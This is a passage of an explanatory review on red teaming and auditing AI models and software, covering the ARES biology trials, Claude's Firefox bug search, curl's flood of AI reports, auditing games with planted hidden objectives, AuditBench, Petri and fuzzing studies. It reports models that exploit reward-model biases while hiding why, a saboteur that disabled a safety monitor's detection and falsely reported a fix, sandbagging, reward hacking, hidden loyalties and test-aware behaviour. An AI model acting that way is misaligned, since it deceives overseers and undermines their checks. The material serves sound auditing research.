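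Faculty has published some evidence of a benefit. Seven biology experts from SecureBio tested two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, using ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. Faculty varied the order of the sessions so that practice wouldn't favour either method. Participants generated hundreds of conversations across their ARES sessions, compared with a median of five per chat-window session, although some of the chat-window conversations ran to 50 messages.

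Risk scores generally rose with ARES, but only the willingness score showed a consistent, statistically significant increase on both models. Part of the rise may come from volume alone, since the worst of several hundred conversations will usually be worse than the worst of five. Running more conversations still helps a developer find the worst case, but the higher scores don't mean that the individual automated conversations were better attacks. Participants still preferred working by hand for creative or highly contextual probing.

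The experiment compared the whole tool with a chat window, so it can't show how much the option of taking over a conversation contributed. A further experiment could give two groups the same automated conversations and let only one group continue them by hand.

Reading time could also become a problem. Clarke says experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to explore an entire domain, and reading 200 conversations at three minutes each would take all ten. Experts therefore have to rely on the automatic scores to choose what to read, and the participants had mixed trust in those scores. If a dangerous answer gets too low a score because the scoring model is weak in biology, the expert may never open that conversation.

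### Firefox and reports that maintainers could use

A developer testing its own model can decide how much checking to do, but when the flaw is in someone else's product, the people who receive the report also have to check it. In January 2026, Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to search the code of Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Firefox isn't an AI system, but the project is a well-documented case of a model finding flaws and people passing them on to the maintainers.

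*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the handoff changed as the work went on. Claude reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. One Anthropic researcher confirmed it on a separate machine, two more also confirmed it, and the team sent Mozilla a description with a proposed fix. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

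Three people couldn't keep checking each result at that pace. After the team shared a few more hand-checked findings, Mozilla encouraged it to send everything in bulk, even when nobody was sure a crash had security implications. This moved much of the triage to Mozilla, whose staff knew the code better and could tell Anthropic which kinds of report they wanted.

In two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files and the team submitted 112 reports. Mozilla recognized 22 security vulnerabilities among them, about one for every five reports. It rated 14 high in severity, seven moderate and one low, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* counts the other 90 as additional bugs. The 14 equal almost a fifth of all the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

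These grades carry more weight than those in the Llama Scout trial, because the product's own security team assigned them. They still don't measure how easily an attacker could use the flaws. Anthropic asked Claude to turn the reported bugs into working attacks, ran the test several hundred times and spent about $4,000. Claude succeeded with two bugs, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections.

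Mozilla's team said it trusted the reports partly because each came with a minimal test case (the smallest input that triggers the fault), a detailed demonstration of the problem and a proposed fix. SC Media reported that the test cases let Mozilla's staff reproduce each issue quickly. Ben Asher and colleagues also gave Claude tools for checking its own work as it searched, so it could discard some mistakes before anyone saw them.

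Such checks are easier to build for some AI flaws than for others. If an attack makes an agent send a private file to a stranger, a developer can rerun it and see whether the file is sent. If an attack elicits dangerous scientific advice, rerunning it produces another answer that an expert must judge. Findings from automation-first testing should therefore be easier to hand over for hijacked agents than for harmful advice, even when both searches find the same number of successful attacks.

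In April 2026, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported that early access to Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, had helped Mozilla identify 271 vulnerabilities before it released Firefox 150. That is about twelve times as many as in the earlier project.

### The flood of reports at curl

The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience. It used to pay rewards for security reports, and people began sending reports that AI had written and nobody had properly checked. To stop this, project leader Daniel Stenberg added a form that asked whether the sender had used AI, but LWN recounts that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning senders failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended its rewards in January 2026, the same month Claude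 was searching Firefox.

Reports took almost no effort to write and might earn a cash reward, so senders exaggerated and labelled every one critical. Those labels were useless for triage, because the maintainers had to read each report to find out whether it described a real flaw.

Stenberg also knows of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports to curl that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Asking senders whether they had used AI would therefore have been a poor filter, even if everyone had answered honestly. Requiring a test case that reproduces the fault would probably work better, though a small project would still have to run the tests.

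Anthropic also had more to lose than the anonymous people who sent reports to curl. It worked with Mozilla under its own name, checked its first reports carefully and changed what it sent when Mozilla asked. Someone with a disposable account could send a false report and face no consequences.

In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as part of Project Glasswing. Maintainers who run the search themselves still have to triage the findings, but they can choose when to start, and they can stop if they have more findings than they can handle.

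## Audits of models with a planted flaw

Mozilla could tell Anthropic which reported Firefox flaws were real, but neither could count the flaws Claude had missed. Most red teaming has this problem, because testers list only the flaws they find. Researchers can test for misses by deliberately training a flaw into a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and checking whether they find it. If the researchers include some models without the flaw, they can also count false alarms.

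The design also addresses part of the severity problem, because the researchers decide beforehand which flaw matters. An auditor who reports twenty harmless oddities but misses the planted flaw has failed.

### Four human teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) turned this idea into an "auditing game". The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The habits all served one objective, which was to score well with reward models (the programs that grade a model's answers during training) by exploiting their biases. To win, auditors had to identify that objective.

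In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how the original researchers planted the flaw and repeat the process on a Llama model. They first trained the Llama model on invented documents describing 52 biases, then trained it to exploit most of them and to hide why it did so. The model also exploited biases it had read about but never been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

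*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The training data seems to have been the best route to it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, helped auditors win this auditing game by letting them trace odd behaviour back to the data that taught it. In the original game, the researchers had trained one such tool on the planted documents, an advantage an outside auditor would rarely have.

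### What the automated auditors inherited

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, then gave the same challenge to AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time, and the success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and an outer program combined their findings.

Four human teams are too few for a precise comparison. If each team had the pooled agents' 42% chance of winning, three or more of the four would win about one time in five. With a single agent's 13% chance, that would happen less than 1% of the time. So the teams probably did better than one agent working alone, but they may not have done better than the pooled system.

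Pooling the agents' results also helped less than the number of agents might suggest. At least one of four independent agents would succeed 43% of the time. Since the system ran many agents, either they tended to make the same mistakes or the outer program often failed to choose a correct answer when an agent had found one. Bricken and colleagues did notice that single agents fixated on early hypotheses. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't.

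Humans went first in this sequence, and the agents started with much of what people had already worked out. They had chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, of which interpretability and training-data search proved key to winning. The researchers had also used the same game to develop the agents. They took precautions against overfitting the agents to it, but accept that the results may be unrepresentative. The 42% therefore reflects both the agents' skill and the work of people who knew the answer.

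Anthropic's 2026 experiment comes closest to separating the two. Without the training data, automated auditors won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. With a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, they won between 12% and 15% of the time. This shows that much of the agents' earlier success depended on one kind of evidence, which a real audit may lack. Harmful examples might be extremely rare in the data, or no particular data might be responsible for the flaw. The experiment doesn't show that people are better investigators, because losing the data would presumably have hurt human teams too.

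Bricken and colleagues built two other agents, which show how much it helps when people name the behaviour they suspect or check the results. One writes tests for a behaviour that a person has named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

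### Petri's transcripts and a human reader

Anthropic developed that last approach further in Petri, an open-source auditing tool for automation-first testing. Each test starts from a seed, a short instruction that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model generates the scene, including the user, the tools and their output, and adapts to whatever the target model does. A judge model scores the transcripts and picks out the most interesting. People then read those transcripts and revise the scenarios.

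*Petri* (Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and the company has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But nobody had a full list of those models' flaws, so the runs couldn't show what Petri had missed.

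Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether an audit could identify models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. They used five models and had trained three of them for sabotage. Petri, an automated auditing tool, ran first and produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seed instructions. One researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

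The researcher classified all five models correctly. Petri's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, although its judge had scored nearly all the incriminating transcripts correctly. Averaging thousands of transcripts hid this evidence, because even the two harmless models behaved erratically. The researcher recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off the monitor's misbehaviour detection and reported that the fault was fixed.

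Reading every transcript in two hours would have left about three and a half seconds for each, so the expert needed Petri's scores, but he couldn't have relied on its conclusions. The useful handoff was a ranked set of original conversations, much like the one ARES gives to biology experts. However, the audit involved only one expert and five models. He knew he was looking for sabotage, and nobody had trained the models to hide it. Petri's average scores alone would have exposed all three sabotaging models if they had been compared with an ordinary released Claude model, which misbehaves much less.

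People also influence Petri's results before it starts. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) changed the material given to Petri's auditor model before it tested coding agents. They used existing models without planted flaws, in four pairings of auditor and target. Among other behaviours, they looked for reward hacking, which here meant using a workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task.

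Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration cut the average reward-hacking score, on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one of four pairings and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In the other two, scores were at the bottom of the scale with or without the codebase. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, but the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase. A short human explanation of the idea helped nearly as much as a collection of examples, although the benefit disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently. They found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions, the other two behaviours they tested.

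Studies also disagree about the effect of the codebase. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reported that real prompts, tools and code made audits much harder to tell from ordinary use, without significantly changing how often models cheated. But when Slater and colleagues used the same materials, reward hacking fell in three of four pairings. Developers comparing two Petri scores should therefore check that the auditor received the same material both times.

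### Fifty-six models with known flaws

AuditBench applies the auditing game on a larger scale. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to disclose it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools. It won if any of its ten final guesses was right. This scoring is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

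| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of an earlier Petri run | 30.9% |
| Tools that sample the target's text in unusual ways | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same tools, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| A tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The third and fourth rows offer unusually direct evidence about handoffs from people to automation. Two of the three sampling techniques came from the human auditing game. Giving them to the agent made no difference, partly because the agent never used the tool in two thirds of the runs that offered one. Once people had automated the tedious part, success rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. An automated auditor may need to be given a working routine as well as the technique.

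The second row shows how a handoff can backfire. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that started with nothing. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised. The summaries helped agents identify one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But agents identified another behaviour, withholding information to protect animals, in 37 runs instead of 60.

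Early findings can therefore narrow a later search even when they come from automation. The agents might have done better with more suitable findings, because Petri's standard seeds mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and few of the planted flaws were of that kind. Treutlein and colleagues' researcher did not have this mismatch. He also read the underlying conversations closely, whereas the agents sometimes misread the summaries. When Petri described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the agents mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

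AuditBench doesn't weight its flaws by severity. The agent could reliably detect flattery and self-promotion through chat alone because they appeared in ordinary replies. It often missed two arguably more serious flaws, the secret loyalty and one where the model hid messages in training data for other models.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that gets a model to describe what it has learned. They reported 59% success on AuditBench, about the same as the 58.0% now listed for the best sampling tool. On the Llama copy of the auditing game's model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 planted behaviours but never the objective behind them. The audit was productive by number of findings, but it failed by the rules of the game. The add-on also produces false reports of flaws in models that have none, so someone would have to check each report.

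Models with planted flaws would suit a direct test of whether people or automated agents should go first. A person can't play the same auditing game twice, because they already know the answer, but AuditBench has 14 different planted behaviours. Researchers could have people investigate some of the models first and agents investigate the others first, then give each group's findings to the other.

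### Planted flaws and natural ones

The way researchers plant a flaw can matter more than who looks for it. Across all the tools, agents identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on AuditBench's easiest type of model and 22.2% on its hardest. With the best tool, agents reached 86.6% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were less strongly trained not to confess it. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

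Human auditors face the same problem. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team train models to underperform on tests while another team tried to identify them. In a practice round, where the first team made a token effort to hide the flaw, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked. In the real round, the first team trained its models to imitate a weaker model and gave them distracting habits. The auditors had 160 person-hours and classified one of five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, still fewer than expected from tossing a coin.

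The auditors could repair the flaw more easily than they could detect it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it also improved some models without the flaw. A developer could therefore train every model this way without first working out which ones needed it.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves traces that interpretability tools can detect, while a flaw that arose gradually over ordinary training might not. Auditors in these games also know that someone has probably planted a flaw, and roughly what kind. But a planted flaw can be harder to find when the people who plant it are trying to hide it, as Taylor and colleagues' first team was. A model trained directly to underperform also has no need to reason about its plan in writing, whereas a model that came to underperform by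 itself might do so where an auditor could read it.

Natural flaws could also stay hidden if a model recognizes the test. Anthropic used its new interpretability tool on Claude in a simulation where it could take destructive actions while coding. The tool's output suggested that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although Claude never said so, compared with less than 1% of the time in real conversations. The three sabotaging models that Petri and its human reader caught had not been trained to behave well when observed.

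## People and automated fuzzers in software testing

It is easier to compare what people and automation find in ordinary programs than in language models, because a language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which ordinary programs rarely do. Software testers have also had decades to learn how to combine human testing with fuzzing, a form of automated attack. Godefroid (2020) defines fuzzing as automatically generating and running tests to find security vulnerabilities, and credits it with finding thousands of them.

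### How a fuzzer works and why it stalls

A fuzzer usually starts with a few sample inputs, or seeds, such as small image files for a program that displays images. It changes them at random, runs the program on each altered file and checks for crashes. Most altered files only make the program run code that earlier inputs had already reached, and the fuzzer discards them. If one reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Over millions of runs, it reaches code deeper in the program.

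Automated attackers of language models follow a similar loop, but they are guided by a judge's score instead of by whether an input reaches new code. Success is easier to recognize in fuzzing because a program either crashes or doesn't, although many crashes pose no security risk. Fuzzing also runs on a very large scale. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects.

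Fuzzers often get stuck where a program requires an exact value. *Driller* (2016) distinguishes general input, such as a user's name, from specific input, such as a code that the program calculates from that name. The program accepts almost any name, but only one code for it. A random guess at a four-byte code has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right, and a fuzzer that tracks only whether an input reaches new parts of the program can't tell how close a wrong guess was.

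A fuzzer can also stall when the program's code is easy to reach. *SandPuppy*, by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, gives the example of a maze in which each typed letter moves the player one step. The same few lines of code handle every step, so the fuzzer soon runs nearly all of them. After that, it rates an input that stops one step from the exit no higher than one that never leaves the start. A person would notice straight away that the program is a maze.

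### Two programs or a thousand

In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Ziegler and colleagues (2020) report the closest thing this field has to a controlled test of the order of human and automated work. They thought that security researchers tend to study one piece of software at length before they have any sign that it contains bugs. They compared this approach, which they called depth-first search, with a breadth-first one, in which people do the minimum needed to start a fuzzer on one program, move on to the next, and come back only after the fuzzer has had time to run.

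Twelve people from US Cyber Command took part in November 2019, in two teams of six with similar experience. After a day of training, one team worked depth-first for four working days and then breadth-first for four, while the other team did the reverse. All the targets came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. When working depth-first, teams studied two programs, a remote-login service called dropbear and a web server called uhttpd. When working breadth-first, they could choose from about 1,000 other packages, and their leaders encouraged them to give up quickly on difficult ones.

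The participants mainly produced harnesses, set-ups that feed a fuzzer's inputs into the program. Nosco and colleagues ran each harness three separate times, for 24 hours each, and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team | Week | Approach | Harnesses | Bugs found in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| A | 2 | Breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| B | 1 | Breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
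| B | 2 | Depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Across both teams, an average run found 75 bugs with the breadth-first harnesses and about seven with the depth-first ones. Breadth-first search produced five times as many harnesses, and each found about twice as many bugs. The team that used breadth-first search in its first week also did far better with it, so practice can't explain the gap. The three separate comparisons had p-values of 0.032 to 0.038, above the researchers' strict threshold of 0.020, but the combined comparison had a p-value of 0.002.

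Both approaches used people and fuzzers, and both required people to build a harness first. They differed in how much human analysis came before the automated results. The experiment therefore supports a particular kind of automation-first testing, in which people prepare many targets with little work on each, then use the results to decide where to look harder.

The biggest weakness of the study by Nosco and colleagues is its choice of targets. A thousand packages contain more bugs than the two depth-first programs, which were also harder than average to analyse. They concede this, but reply that real systems are like that, and that they wanted to show the advantage of a wide choice. This is a fair answer for a team that must secure a whole router. A team responsible for only one program can't switch to easier ones, although it could divide that program into parts and treat each as a target.

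The counting method also favoured fuzzing. The bug counts came from running the harnesses, so they wouldn't include a flaw that someone noticed by reading the code. Software removed duplicates, which is less reliable than checking each bug by hand. The two team leaders were also investigators on the study, which set out to improve on depth-first search. Most of the people who applied had less than two years' experience, so a team of experts might have found much more in dropbear.

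The breadth-first weeks may have found more severe bugs. Both turned up several bugs that let a program write outside its allotted memory, which attackers can often exploit, and neither depth-first week did. But nobody scored the bugs for severity, and the researchers urge anyone who repeats the experiment to do so. Dropbear and uhttpd run by default and accept network connections, so one serious flaw in either could matter more than forty in packages that few people install.

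Nosco and colleagues offer a rule for choosing targets that makes this trade-off explicit:

profit = (likelihood of success × value of success) − (time needed × skill needed).

Their experiment shows that breadth-first search can make finding bugs more likely and reduce the time and skill each one takes. It did not measure how valuable the bugs were. Searching a single target in depth can still be worthwhile when that target is very valuable. They cite researchers at Google who spent a year on Apple's Safari browser with custom-built tools and found 26 bugs.

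Participants generally preferred breadth-first work. They felt less frustrated and less doubtful doing it, though also less like part of a team, and all agreed that novices could contribute to it more easily. During the depth-first weeks, novices found useful information online at the start and then had little to do. Breadth-first work let them clear the simple targets and write notes on the hard ones for more experienced colleagues. The bug counts don't separate the targets that were handed over, so we can't tell from them how well the handoff worked.

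### Helping a fuzzer that is stuck

People can also step in only after automation stalls. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) tried this with workers recruited online who needed no knowledge of computer science. They started from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which fully automatic systems searched for flaws in specially written programs. Some of those systems later competed against human teams. They had trouble following the logic of certain programs but did surprisingly well when people suggested inputs.

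The researchers' system, HaCRS, ran the search by itself and gave people small tasks. Each worker saw a short description of a program, examples of earlier sessions and a window for using the program, and tried to make the program do something new. The system showed a score for reaching new code, along with messages that the program contained but hadn't yet displayed. The fuzzer then altered the worker's input, and the system could show the results to other workers as examples. In red-teaming terms, people and the fuzzer worked in alternating rounds.

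The test covered 85 programs from the contest, all of which used text that a person could read and type. Driller, the tool introduced in the 2016 paper, was the existing automated remedy for stalling. It analyses a program's conditions and calculates inputs that satisfy them.

| Source of inputs | Programs crashed, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Online workers alone | 0 |
| Online workers and five computing students | 1 |
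| Fuzzer alone | 28 |
| Fuzzer and Driller | 36 |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 |
| Fuzzer, Driller and people | 56 |

People would have scored zero or one in a contest against automation, but adding them to the best automated system raised its total by 20 programs, or 55%. This is perhaps the clearest evidence from any field that one side's score alone is a poor guide to how much it can add to the other's.

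On their own, people reached a median of 47% of the programs' code, slightly more than the fuzzer's 43%. But they mostly used the programs as intended, which rarely causes a crash. The fuzzer was poor at generating sensible inputs but good at altering them in ways that caused crashes. With a calculator program, for example, people typed valid equations, and the fuzzer crashed it by inserting a symbol they hadn't tried.

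In another case, a program for storing song lyrics rejected certain words and had a flaw that crashed it if someone entered enough near-misspellings of them. The program also displayed a depressing message when it started. Workers took this as a hint and tried words from the banned list, while the automated tool produced gibberish. The two sets of inputs reached similar amounts of code, so they would have scored about equally on the usual measure of progress. When the researchers ran a fuzzer for an hour on each set, only the human set led to the crash.

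After Shoshitaishvili and colleagues added hints to the system's requests, such as unseen messages and alternative values to try, the number of useful inputs from workers roughly doubled on programs whose purpose was easy to grasp and nearly tripled on the rest. The system also had to prepare the fuzzer's inputs for workers to read, because they often contain unprintable characters. It removed unnecessary characters and made the others readable where it could.

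The researchers paid just over 300 online workers about $2,000 in total for more than 21,000 distinct inputs, or roughly nine cents each. That money covered all of their experiments, so the workers' pay came to at most about $100 for each extra program crashed. Building the system would have cost far more.

The programs were small, and their designers had put at least one flaw in each, so the gain may not carry over to software as large as a browser. Workers also added little on programs that needed technical knowledge and had no obvious purpose, such as compression tools, where Driller did better. The researchers counted crashes without grading their severity. They compared automation with and without human help, but did not test when to ask for that help.

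### A line of guidance from a person or a model

*Ijon* (2020) lets an analyst change what a fuzzer counts as progress, rather than the inputs it starts from, usually by adding one line to the program's code. In the maze, that line makes the fuzzer treat each new player position as a discovery, just as it treats newly reached code. The fuzzer then keeps any input that reaches a new square, and eventually one of them reaches the exit. The same method let a fuzzer complete levels of Super Mario Bros. and exposed ten vulnerabilities in Cyber Grand Challenge programs that leading automated tools had missed.

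An analyst who writes such a line passes on an understanding of the program rather than a finding, but must first read the code, which takes time and expertise. Paliath and colleagues automated this step with SandPuppy, which doesn't use a language model. It runs a fuzzer for a while, records how the program's variables change, and picks out those that behave like counters or positions. SandPuppy found previously unknown flaws in two real programs.

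Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the analyst's job to language models in *AIJon*. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 annotate Super Mario Bros. On the 18 levels that the fuzzer could complete, it took about as long with the model's annotations as with those of Ijon's creators (4% less time on average), although individual levels took from a third of the time to four times as long.

They then tried real software, using Magma, a benchmark that reintroduces known types of flaw into nine open-source projects. They chose 72 flaws whose location an ordinary fuzzer, AFL++, could already reach, and measured whether annotations helped trigger them. GPT-4.1 wrote the annotations and another model, o3, criticized them. Each set-up ran ten times, for 24 hours each time.

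The annotations didn't help overall. AFL++ triggered 38 of the flaws without them and 34 with the models' annotations. Of those 34, 16 appeared sooner than before and 18 later. Annotations the researchers wrote by hand led to 37, including two that AFL++ had missed. The language models could therefore more or less replace the human analyst, who added almost nothing on this benchmark.

Vadayath and colleagues traced the problem to annotations diverting the fuzzer's effort. In one project, with hand-written annotations, the fuzzer reached one flaw's location more than a billion times in a day, compared with 18 million times without them. It reached another flaw's location only half as often as it did without annotations, and took hours longer to trigger that flaw. Annotations also kept sending the fuzzer back to flaws it had already triggered. It triggered one flaw after reaching its location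 about 4 million times, then reached that location another 60 million times before the day ended.

Similarly, the auditing agents that read Petri's summaries asked fewer questions of their own. A human hint can make an automated search more effective in one place but less effective everywhere else. Annotating one flaw at a time only partly solved the problem. In the database SQLite, it raised the number of flaws triggered with the models' annotations from six to eight, but each of the 15 annotated flaws needed its own copy of the program and a full day of fuzzing. With hand-written annotations, the number stayed at seven.

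The Magma results may understate the value of human guidance, because Ijon is mainly meant to open up parts of a program that fuzzers can't explore, and the researchers included only flaws that AFL++ had already reached. On the other hand, the annotators knew where the flaws were, which gave them an advantage. The models were also old by 2026, but newer ones might not change the result much, since human experts did no better.

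*IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, by Ijon's creators at RUB-SysSec, suggests limiting the diversion by running the annotated fuzzer beside several ordinary ones, which pick up its solution to a difficult part and ignore the steps that led there. Vadayath and colleagues did pair the two kinds, but each pair had only two processor cores, so every annotated fuzzer replaced an ordinary one. A team with more machines could use one for the annotated fuzzer and lose little ordinary fuzzing. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) note that the field still has no systematic plan for studying how best to combine people and fuzzers.

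### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

A team whose fuzzer is finding flaws more slowly can buy more computing instead of asking for human help. Böhme and Falk studied how much this helps by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same flaws in half the time. But finding one more flaw in the same time could take twice as many machines, and the flaw after that would take twice as many again. At that rate, ten more flaws would take about a thousand times as many.

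They explain the result with a model in which each test input is like a ball drawn at random from an urn and then put back. If an input has probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of revealing flaw *i*, the expected number of different flaws found after *n* inputs is

S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>].

Suppose one input in a thousand would reveal a program's first flaw, one in a million its second, and one in a billion its third. Ten thousand random inputs will almost certainly reveal the first but have only a 1% chance of revealing the second. Each flaw takes about a thousand times as many inputs to find as the one before. Real programs have more flaws and smaller gaps between them, but the number of inputs needed to find each new flaw rises for the same reason.

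Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by recording single-machine runs and dividing the times, which assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly. Real machines can't, so the number needed should be higher than estimated. The urn model is also simpler than the fuzzers they tested, which learn from inputs that reach new code, although the measurements from those fuzzers followed much the same pattern.

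The result is partly bad for defenders, because finding new flaws takes many machines, while anyone can find the old ones again with few. But it also makes flaws harder for attackers to find once defenders have fixed the ones they found. If a defender used a hundred times its normal number of machines, found five more critical flaws and fixed them, an attacker would need a hundred times as many machines as the defender had used to find another five at most.

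But this pattern applies to running the same fuzzer in the same way, and people can improve its chances of finding flaws. In the lyrics program, human inputs helped the fuzzer find a flaw within an hour that it had been missing. A useful seed can therefore help as much as doubling the computing budget many times. Human help seems most valuable once automation has found the easy flaws and each new one takes a lot of computing to find.

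### Estimating the chance of a new technique

A team needs some way of telling when that point has come. Nobody knows the probabilities in the urn model beforehand, but a statistical method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gets round this. Applied to red teaming, it starts from a list of successful attacks sorted by technique. If *n* attacks have succeeded and *f*<sub>1</sub> techniques appear exactly once among them, then

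chance that the next success uses a new technique ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*.

Techniques found only once are called singletons. If a list has many of them, testing has probably missed other rare techniques. If every technique on the list has been found dozens of times, few common ones can still be missing.

The same urn model shows why the formula works, if *p*<sub>i</sub> is now the probability that a success uses technique *i*. The chance that the next success uses a technique not yet seen is the sum of *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> over all techniques. The expected number of singletons is the sum of *n* *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Dividing the second sum by *n* gives almost exactly the first.

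Here is how a developer might use it to choose between more automated attacks and more human ones. All the figures are invented.

| | Automation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks so far | 1,000 | 50 |
| Techniques seen exactly once | 12 | 8 |
| Chance that the next success is new | 1.2% | 16% |
| Cost per success | $1 | $100 |
| Expected cost of a new technique | about $83 | $625 |

The next human success is 13 times as likely as the next automated one to reveal a new technique, but automation still finds new techniques for less than a seventh of the price, so the developer should keep the automated attacker running for now. If the chance that its next success reveals a new technique fell below 0.16%, each new technique would cost more than $625, and people would become the better choice. The method can therefore help the developer decide when to switch, which may be more useful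 than a fixed rule about who goes first.

If the techniques that people find are on average more than seven and a half times as harmful as those that automation finds, they are the better buy even at $625 each. The cost per success should also include checking. If reviewing each automated success costs another dollar, the cost of finding a new technique by automation doubles to about $167.

The estimates are rough when the numbers are small. Another 50 human successes from the same testers might easily have produced five or eleven singletons instead of eight, which would put the cost at about $1,000 or $455. Findings also count as new only if they are new to the developer. If people's singletons are already on the automated attacker's list, finding more like them is worth very little.

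The method is less reliable for language models than for a simple fuzzer because it assumes that each success is an independent draw and that the probabilities stay the same. An automated attacker that learns from its successes keeps changing its own probabilities, often in favour of one trick that works. The estimated chance of finding something new might then be close to zero, even though a fresh copy of the same attacker would try a different approach. Repairs also change the probabilities, because retraining a model can block a whole family of attacks.

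Counting is also harder for language models, because fuzzers can often tell crashes apart by where in the code they happen, but someone has to decide whether two attacks use the same technique. Finer categories produce more singletons, which makes the search look less complete. Mistakes by the judge have a similar effect, since a false success may resemble nothing else on the list and be counted as a new technique. If six of the 12 singletons in 1,000 successes were such mistakes, the estimated rate of discovery would be 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Before relying on the estimate, a developer should have a person check the singletons, which takes little time because there are so few.

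## AI agents and professionals in penetration tests

Most of the comparisons so far counted flaws without grading them, but professional penetration testers routinely grade each finding in their reports. In a penetration test, an organization authorizes testers to attack its systems as an intruder would, to find weaknesses and show how much damage an intruder could do with them. Unlike a fuzzer, a penetration tester can combine weaknesses in different systems. For instance, a tester might use a weak password on a printer to reach an office computer, then use a file on that computer to reach a database.

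The two main studies of people and AI agents in this field use the same scale to convert grades to points. *Beyond Automation* defines the grades roughly as follows.

| Grade | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | Complete control of a machine or its main function |
| High | 5 | Substantial access or sensitive data, without complete control |
| Medium | 3 | Real but limited harm |
| Low | 2 | A minor weakness |
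| Informational | 1 | Useful information, with no demonstrated harm |

The points are a judgement too. Four Low findings equal one Critical finding, and few system owners would make that trade.

Experts can apply these grades fairly consistently. In *Beyond Automation*, two experts graded 128 findings separately and agreed on 115. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86, far higher than among the reviewers who re-rated attacks for Ganguli and colleagues. The security experts had an easier job because they graded only findings that had already passed a check against the evidence.

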